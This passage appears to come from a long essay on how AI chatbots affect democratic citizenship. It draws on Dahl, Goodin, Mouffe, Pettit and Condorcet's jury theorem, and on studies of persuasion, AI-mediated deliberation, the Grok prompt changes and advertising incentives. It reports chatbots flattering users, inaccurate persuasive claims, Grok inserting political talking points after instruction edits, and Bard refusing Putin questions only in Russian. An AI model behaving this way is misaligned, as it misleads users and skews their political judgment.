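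People who use such tutors say they learn from them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that gives voting advice, and users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they had gained understanding of the political landscape. Compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, daily users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher level of learning. If these reports are accurate, the gap is a problem for Dahl's requirement of equal opportunity. However, people with moderately low confidence in their political abilities were also more likely to report learning than the most confident.

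Feeling informed is a poor guide to being informed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) suits Dahl's purposes better because it tested people's knowledge and confidence separately, before and after they discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. If a chatbot raised people's confidence without raising their knowledge, they would be less able to notice what they still had to find out.

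Chatbots may matter most as political tutors where other sources are scarce. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics made up 3–4% of the conversations in two public collections, and that people mostly used the chatbot for practical political tasks. Politics made up a higher share in places with more constrained media and internet access. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people use chatbots in place of information that is hard to get elsewhere.

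A stronger test would be to give randomly chosen voters access to a chatbot for some months before a referendum, then check what they knew and whether they voted in line with their own priorities. The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk call a vote correct if the person would have made the same choice with full information. This measure is hard to apply to Ana because her priorities are changing during those months, partly through her conversations with the chatbot. Researchers would have to decide whether to judge her vote by the priorities she started with or the ones she ended with.

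### Goodin: deliberation in one person's head

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000) that, because millions of citizens cannot all talk to one another, much of democratic deliberation has to take place inside each person's head, as people imagine how a decision looks to others. He thought novels, films and contact with different kinds of people could help them do this, and he meant this internal deliberation to supplement public discussion. He and Simon Niemeyer later studied an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their views more while absorbing information than during the formal discussion that followed.

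An AI partner could enrich such thinking. Ana may find it hard to imagine what a man with motor neurone disease wants from the law, or why a disabled woman fears it would pressure her to die. A chatbot can describe both positions in detail. But if it adapts its descriptions to Ana, the people she imagines may think much as she does. Models can also leave out unusual views altogether. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which summaries written by language models systematically under-represented minority perspectives.

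The same paper describes an experiment by Enríquez that comes close to the Socratic exercise whose loss Mill regretted. A model prompted people to spell out supporting arguments but added no information. Afterwards they took less extreme positions, apparently because they had considered other people's perspectives rather than because their arguments had improved. They felt as much in control as people in the other conditions. If this holds up, questions from a chatbot may help Ana more than an essay for each side.

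AI could also replace citizens' thinking. *Habermolt* (2026) explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take more attention than most people can give. The representatives might reach a sensible decision without the citizens having to imagine anyone else's situation. Ana does something similar if she asks the chatbot which way to vote and thinks no further about it. To distinguish using AI to help with thinking from using it to replace thinking, researchers could ask people to explain their vote and count the affected groups they mention. Members of those groups could then judge whether they recognise themselves in the description.

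### Schumpeter and Mouffe: rivalry without agreement

The economist Joseph Schumpeter asked far less of citizens. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described democracy as a method for choosing leaders through competition for votes. He thought most people reason badly about politics, and that politicians and advertisers largely manufacture what passes for the will of the people. On his view, it hardly matters whether Ana gets her opinions from a chatbot, a pastor or a poster, as long as rival parties can compete for her vote and she can help vote the winners out. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had a small effect, which would reassure him. Even a large effect might not alarm him if every party could use the same tools.

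Persuasion would damage Schumpeter's kind of democracy if it ended the competition for votes. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which an elite can pay to shift public support before a majority vote. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, public preferences become "something closer to a choice variable for elites". The elite tends to push opinion towards an even split, because it can then change the majority cheaply if its own interests change. These results are deduced from assumptions, and the basic version of the model has no rival elite. Evidence that competition was ending would be that incumbents lost less often, or proof that challengers could not reach the same voters.

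The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe also doubts that reasoning will bring citizens to agreement, but she wants them to care about politics and fight over it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who oppose one another's ideas but accept one another's right to defend them. She distrusts consensus because it hides the fact that somebody lost. In her terms, a chatbot could do harm by softening Ana's angry letter to her member of parliament until no conflict remained. It could also do harm by agreeing with Ana that everyone on the other side is cruel, since that would turn adversaries into enemies.

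*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans had a short conversation with a chatbot that took on a party identity and either shared or opposed their view on an issue they had chosen. The researchers measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other one, a gap that averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with talking to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap by 5.3 points, and talking to a disagreeing one from their own party reduced it by 3.1.

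People's own positions on the issue did not detectably change. Mouffe could welcome this, because they felt less hostile without giving up their views. But the chatbot that reduced hostility most was an opponent who agreed with them. Mouffe cares about opponents who disagree, and their effect disappeared when the researchers kept only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. Nearly all the effects had gone by a second survey at least four weeks later. People also found the conversations that broke their expectations less satisfying, so a company that relies on users' ratings has little reason to offer them.

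### Persuasion that nobody else hears

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that doctors in a country with assisted dying often end patients' lives without asking them. If someone said this at a public meeting, a doctor in the audience could dispute it, a reporter could check it, and other voters would learn that the claim was circulating. When the chatbot says it to Ana in private, nobody else hears it, and the chatbot could tell her neighbour the opposite without either of them finding out. Listeners are bad at spotting inaccurate claims themselves, so they depend heavily on other people to challenge those claims.

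Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, expects personalised AI to create narrower echo chambers than social media did and to isolate people from the public forum. This is a forecast, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is evidence against it for short conversations. But the public can lose something even if nobody's views become more extreme. Mill observed that social stigma leads people to disguise unpopular opinions rather than abandon them, so the opinions persist in small circles without affecting public life. If Ana tells only the chatbot about her doubts, the rest of the choir will never learn that she has changed her mind, and others with the same doubts will go on thinking they are alone.

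Private persuasion is much older than chatbots, however, and democracies have lived with it.

| Setting | Does the listener know what the speaker wants? | Who else can answer? | Can the listener influence the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | Yes, the canvasser names a party | Rival canvassers at the same door | A little, since canvassers report what they hear |
| Confession | Largely, since the church's teaching is public | Nobody hears what the priest said | Hardly |
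| Talk at home | Usually, after years together | Other relatives and friends | Yes |
| Chatbot | Not reliably | Nobody, unless the user shares the reply | Often too easily, but only in her own conversations |

Confession is the hardest case for anyone who objects to privacy as such. It is secret and unequal, it concerns conscience, and a priest could use it to influence a vote. In nineteenth-century France, the historian Jules Michelet attacked confessors' influence over wives, and French politicians later used fear of the clergy as a reason to deny women the vote. The objection therefore carries risks, as the practice does, because concern about hidden influence can become an excuse for treating some citizens as unable to think for themselves.

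Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain what is wrong with persuasion by chatbot. Each of the older settings has a safeguard that compensates for secrecy. The canvasser has rivals, the priest represents a doctrine that anyone can read and criticise, and Ana and her mother can each change the other's mind. A chatbot may lack all of these safeguards.

A conversation with an AI does have the advantage of leaving a transcript. Ana can show a reply to a friend or a doctor and ask whether it is true, which is harder to do with a spoken conversation she only half remembers. Mill went further and opposed the secret ballot, because he thought voters should answer to the public for their choice. Most democracies have decided that protecting voters from pressure matters more. The same reasoning supports keeping Ana's conversations private while making it easy for her to share a claim she wants others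 to check.

### AI as a mediator between people

AI can also take part in discussions where other people do hear the arguments. According to Enríquez and colleagues, citizens' assemblies typically have only 50 to 200 members because they are expensive to run. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) relate this to a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin: it is hard to include everyone, give them equal influence and have them think carefully, all at once. For example, a referendum on assisted dying would include everyone equally but wouldn't require anyone to deliberate. If AI could do some of a mediator's work, many more people could deliberate.

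The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine" built at Google DeepMind, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested in studies with 5,734 UK residents. It works with small groups, usually of five:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
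3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the best ones.
4. The members rank the selected statements and privately criticise the winner. The models then write revised versions for another vote.

Members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. Groups became less divided, as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion in full agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read one another's opinions, agreement did not change. Minorities were not underrepresented in the statements. They made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements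 and 36% in the revised ones.

Like an ordinary chatbot, the Habermas Machine relies on predicted approval, but it needs approval from people who disagree with one another. A chatbot reply that flatters Ana can score well if only someone like Ana rates it, but a group statement that flatters her will score badly with the hospice nurse in her group. Training for approval is therefore less of a problem when the people whose approval counts disagree.

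The experiment was limited in that members never spoke to each other and the machine did not check facts. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so much of the effect may come from mediation itself, with AI making it faster and cheaper. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted discussion organised around the goal of consensus. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a group statement as a fair record of a disagreement. Their 2026 paper accepts that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy. It also suggests including 1,000 people by finding common ground at 100 tables of ten and then among the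 tables, but this still needs testing.

Later trials put AI into live discussions, with mixed results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, so a group could identify the right candidate only by pooling it. An AI facilitator, which did not know the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the facilitator addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately, so private advice from an AI need not isolate people if they are using it to talk to one another.

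In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation, when measured, was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI had influenced the result.

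The tasks probably explain much of the difference between these trials' results. The hiring task had a correct answer and hidden facts, so a reminder to share information could help. The charity task was about values, and each discussion lasted only five minutes. A referendum on assisted dying involves both facts and values. An AI facilitator might help Ana's group find out what the law would permit, but its effect on how they weigh suffering against the risk of pressure would be harder to see and to justify.

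Enríquez and colleagues nevertheless argue that AI should support deliberation at scale. They want it to prompt reflection, summarise thousands of contributions and help keep discussion civil, at a much lower cost per person than human staff. They set out four principles: AI should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality, and add to active citizenship without replacing it. They propose judging such systems by the quality of deliberation rather than by user satisfaction, since users may prefer validation to challenge. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have said from AI that writes the agreement itself. They think the second kind risks taking over the deliberation. By that standard, the Habermas Machine is one of the riskier systems, because it drafts the statements.

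They propose what developers should build, and acknowledge that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings. Their argument is most convincing for groups that would otherwise have no facilitator. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join deliberation with AI facilitation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If an assembly drew mostly AI enthusiasts, it would include more people but represent the public less well.

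Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that people could also talk to an AI one-to-one before a group meets, to learn about the topic and work out what they want to say. They warn that the rapport built in such coaching carries a risk of manipulation. Ana would spend her evenings preparing with the chatbot, then meet the nurse and others who could dispute what it had told her. None of these trials tested that sequence.

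## Why does it matter who controls the systems and how many people share one?

The company that runs Ana's chatbot can change its behaviour in every conversation at once by adding a line to its standing instructions, and she could detect the change only from the replies. Some political philosophers think this power makes her less free even if the company never misuses it. The number of users also matters, because if millions of voters consult the same system before a referendum, one mistake can reach all of them, even though each believes they are deciding alone.

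### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. Pettit's usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while the kindness lasts. A fair law, by contrast, interferes with people without dominating them, provided they can contest it and help to change it. On this account, people are safe only if they have some control over the power above them, even when those who hold it promise to behave well.

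Pettit counts it as interference to deceive people or to shape their beliefs by non-rational means, and anyone who can rewrite an AI confidant's instructions can attempt both. The company can rewrite the instructions of Ana's confidant, and she has no say over them. On Pettit's account, the company therefore dominates her to some degree, however good the confidant's advice has been.

Two of Pettit's critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how probable interference is. A company that would lose customers and face lawsuits for steering people's religious beliefs is unlikely to try, so on their view Ana loses little freedom. This objection is stronger for chatbots than for slavery. Part of what makes a slave's dependence bad is that he must flatter his master and watch his moods, whereas Ana hardly thinks about the company. But outsiders can't easily estimate how likely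 the company is to interfere, and that may change with its owner or finances.

Few people would call a newspaper's readers dominated, even though its owner can also change its editorial position overnight. But those readers all get the same paper, and rival papers would report the change, whereas Ana sees only her own conversations.

### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot then began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, including users who had asked about baseball, video games or the streaming service HBO. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies echoed views that Musk often posts.

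Nearly two days after the change, xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In February, it had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. If these explanations are true, one employee could change what millions of users read without the company deciding to, and the effect on those users would be the same as if the owner had written the instruction.

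People noticed because the change was clumsy. Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended. The replies were also public, so users could compare them. A subtler instruction in private conversations would have been much harder to spot.

Later changes to Grok were deliberate. In June, Grok said that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, and Musk promised to fix this. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used at different times. With the July instructions, Grok replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes another July instruction, to assume that media viewpoints are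 biased.

FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues. An owner can therefore shift the politics of a chatbot's answers within weeks, though not precisely. The test did not measure whether users' opinions changed. For Pettit, the imprecision would not remove the domination, because a slave is dominated even if the master is clumsy.

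### Can users leave?

Companies can reply that nobody has to use their chatbot. The political theorist Robert Taylor argued in *Exit Left* (2017) that being able to leave easily protects people from domination, because it takes away the other side's power over them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in a minute.

If Ana switched chatbots, she would lose three months of notes, but she could explain her situation to the new one in an evening. She might benefit, because the new one would not know what she said about her doubts in the first week. Attachment may discourage her from switching more than the loss of her notes does. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew over a month.

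Knowing when to leave is the harder problem. Users in the eight-week field experiment on basic income only slightly sensed that their chatbot was biased, and competition can't correct a slant that customers don't detect. Switching also helps only if the alternatives are better. Brasil de Fato (2026) reports an estimate by the charity Oxfam that three billionaires hold nearly 90% of the world market for chatbots. Ana could escape one owner's politics by switching, but probably not the tendency to agree with users, which researchers have found in models from many companies.

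### What providers are paid for

How a company makes money affects how likely it is to use its power. Providers sell subscriptions to individuals and charge businesses and developers. Advertising is newer and growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's adverts reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

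EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion in early December, up from $2 billion before the holidays. Annualising scales up a recent period to a full year, so the Cyber Monday shopping peak probably inflates the $3 billion figure.

ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to infer from several turns of conversation what a user wants, then runs an auction among advertisers (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). When Ana asks where to give £200, a large charity might pay to appear beside the answer, while her church's hardship fund probably could not afford to. When OpenAI announced adverts in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, Ana can discount a labelled advert as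 she would an advertising poster.

Adverts give an AI company a reason to keep people talking. Each extra conversation costs the company money under a flat subscription, but with adverts it can bring money in, especially if the user is deciding what to buy. OpenAI introduces its service to advertisers under the heading "Where decisions take shape". This incentive is not evidence that ChatGPT's manner has changed.

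Companies can also use chats to personalise adverts shown elsewhere. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts on its social networks, leaving out subjects such as religion and politics.

Business customers have different interests. A firm that pays for help with contracts, for example, wants accuracy more than validation. This does not necessarily protect Ana, because an AI company can give each product its own instructions. xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without the political instructions, and it answered the same questions much more neutrally.

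### A thousand voters and one adviser

A chatbot can also cause trouble when nobody misuses it, because many people rely on it. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which applies to votes between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is even slightly more likely than not to choose correctly, and the voters' mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

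Take 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 501 of them are, and the probability of this is

P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 501 to 1001,

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 1,001. The result is about 99.9%. On average, 551 voters are right, and chance typically moves that number by only about 16, so it rarely falls below 501.

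Now suppose that 201 of them vote as one adviser recommends, and that the adviser is right 80% of the time. Each of these voters is better informed than before. Of the other 800, about 440 are right. When the adviser is right, there are about 641 correct votes. When the adviser is wrong, there are only about 440, short of the 501 needed for a majority. The majority is therefore right almost exactly as often as the adviser, or 80% of the time.

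The table adds three variations, in which the 201 voters follow the adviser only sometimes or divide themselves among several advisers.

| How the 201 voters decide | Average voter is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, like the other 800 | 55% | 99.9% |
| All follow one adviser | 60% | 80% |
| Each follows the adviser on half of the questions | 58% | 87% |
| Each follows the adviser on a quarter of the questions | 56% | 98% |
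| 67 follow each of three advisers, whose mistakes are independent | 60% | 96% |

These numbers are invented. They illustrate the logic of shared mistakes and estimate nothing about real voters or chatbots.

### Replies to the example

The American philosopher David Estlund argued in a 1994 paper on opinion leaders that a common influence does not automatically destroy independence. Under some conditions, people can defer to a leader, judge better as a result and still make separate mistakes, so the group's judgment improves too. The variations in the table are broadly consistent with his argument. Voters who follow the adviser on only a quarter of the questions, at random and separately from one another, do little damage to the group's accuracy. When the adviser is wrong, enough of them disagree that the majority is usually still right.

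How much this helps depends on when people defer to a chatbot. If voters do so mainly on obscure questions, such as the judicial races in which people asked Claude to choose for them, they may all defer on the same questions, and the chatbot's mistakes on those questions would affect all of them at once.

Real voters were not independent even before chatbots, because they share newspapers, parties and churches. Ana's choir may have followed the pastor on assisted dying for years. A chatbot that draws some members away from the pastor could make the choir's votes more independent. But if one chatbot replaced thousands of different pastors, votes across the country would become less independent.

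The theorem also assumes that voters are right more often than not. If each were right only 45% of the time, a majority of 1,001 independent voters would almost always be wrong. If 201 of them followed the same adviser as before, the majority would be right 80% of the time. Shared advice can therefore help a misinformed electorate, even though it is a danger to a competent one.

Some political questions are factual, such as whether a bill lets doctors act without a patient's request. A chatbot's mistake about this could mislead thousands of voters in the same direction. But many political questions have no answer that everyone would accept as right, such as whether relief from suffering matters more than the risk of pressure on disabled people. The theorem can't be applied to these questions, where the danger is that one company's values influence many votes, or that people vote against their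 own values.

### The same defaults or separate realities

Critics of AI fear that chatbots will move everyone towards the same defaults, but also that each user will end up in a separate reality. These fears seem to contradict each other, yet the legal scholar Gilad Abiri has expressed both. Abiri forecast the narrower echo chambers described earlier, and *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that AI makes the majority's way of knowing the standard for everyone.

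Their argument that AI promotes uniformity starts with training data, which come mostly from the internet and so over-represent English and Western assumptions. Training compresses these data into billions of parameters that nobody can trace back to a source. Later adjustments change the model's output but, they argue, leave its underlying assumptions in place. A religious school that uses AI to plan lessons may therefore bring secular Western reasoning into them.

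In one cited test, the best models scored 80.7% in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. This is good evidence of unequal service, but it does not show that Yoruba speakers change their beliefs. The distinction between a model's output and its underlying knowledge matters less to users, who read only the output. The Grok case suggests that instructions can change that output considerably.

Two findings described earlier are more direct evidence that AI can make people more alike. Writing with AI can make different people's work more similar, and chats with an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Both findings concern effects on people, but the chats were short and the chatbot had no memory.

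The evidence for fragmentation mostly concerns what models write. In the sycophancy tests, many models leaned towards the views of users they had information about. Replies can also vary by language. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. The people in documented delusional spirals did come to believe in a reality that others didn't share, but nobody knows how rare such spirals are.

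Both fears can come true at once, because a model starts from its defaults and departs from them when it has information about the user. Ana may get the same account of the assisted dying bill as everyone else but an account of her church that nobody else would get.

In a vote, a shared mistake can defeat a competent majority, as in the example. A chatbot that only repeated each voter's own opinion would not change the result, but the losing side would be surer that it had been right and perhaps less willing to accept defeat.

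### Remedies aimed at power

A UN report by Special Rapporteur Irene Khan, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (11 June 2026), treats the concentration of power over information as a threat to free expression. UN News' *From ‘media deserts’ to the invisibility of women* (2026) cites the report's figures that a single digital company can have more revenue than the GDP of 130 national governments and that some platforms have over three billion monthly users.

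At the briefing recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, Khan called for regulators free of political influence, less reliance on large companies, support for diverse media, and investment in alternatives such as federated networks, which no single company runs. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’* adds that the report recommends stronger data protection, human rights checks by companies, and rules that let people move their data and use competing services together.

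Khan was equally critical of governments that regulate to censor. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, Khan insists in the report that any restriction on expression be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The report's recommendations do not bind states, and many suit social networks better than AI systems that people confide in privately. For example, a federated network can divide public posts among many operators, but Ana's conversation still takes place on a system that somebody controls.

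Publishing a chatbot's instructions is an easy first step. After the South Africa incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock, IT-Online reports. But when Grok produced antisemitic replies that July, xAI blamed a line that the software developer Simon Willison found was missing from the published history of the instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he recommends updating the public copy automatically whenever the instructions change. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the instructions for its consumer chatbots. Even a complete copy would not show the effects of training or the notes about Ana that the software adds.

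Outside audits can detect those effects because they test the replies. *New York Times* reporters could compare versions of Grok because they had its old instructions and access to the model. *AI chatbots might spread gov't curbs on online speech* describes another audit, in which an oversight board put seven questions about political criticism to ten commercial models. Seven questions can reveal only a crude slant. Auditors would also need long-standing accounts, donated by volunteers or built up with invented users, to see what someone like Ana receives. For Pettit, knowing about the effects would not be enough, because users would also need a regulator or court that could act on the findings.

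Portable memory would make it easier to switch companies. But if Ana moved the notes about her to a new company, the remark about her doubts would go with them and could slant the new chatbot's advice too. She would do better to move the transcripts, which mention her tears at the evening service, and choose what the new chatbot should remember.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several voices, each with a different perspective, instead of a single answer. Ana could read a hospice nurse's view of the bill beside a disability campaigner's. This might help her think, but the voices would usually come from one model and one company. The three advisers in the voting example helped because their mistakes were independent, and the mistakes of three characters played by one model might not be. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that models drift from an assigned character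 within about eight turns, which is a serious weakness in a conversation lasting months. Their paper reviews existing research and calls for trials with users.

Separate systems offer more independence than one system speaking in separate voices, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. Abiri and Towfigh point out that training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most minority communities can't afford. Public money could pay for some alternatives. In 2025, for example, Swiss public universities released an open model called Apertus.

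People also need sources other than AI. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) reports that 24% of people, and 40% of those aged 18 to 24, were using AI for search and retrieval every week by December 2025. The paper proposes treating independent media as public infrastructure, supported by levies or subsidies. This would help voters check a chatbot's claims, whoever runs the chatbot.

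A public chatbot would replace the company's power with the state's, and a state can punish people for what they tell it. The chatbot would need to be at least as independent of ministers as a good public broadcaster, with strict limits on what it could store. Ana might reasonably use it to learn what is in the assisted dying bill and still prefer to discuss her faith elsewhere.
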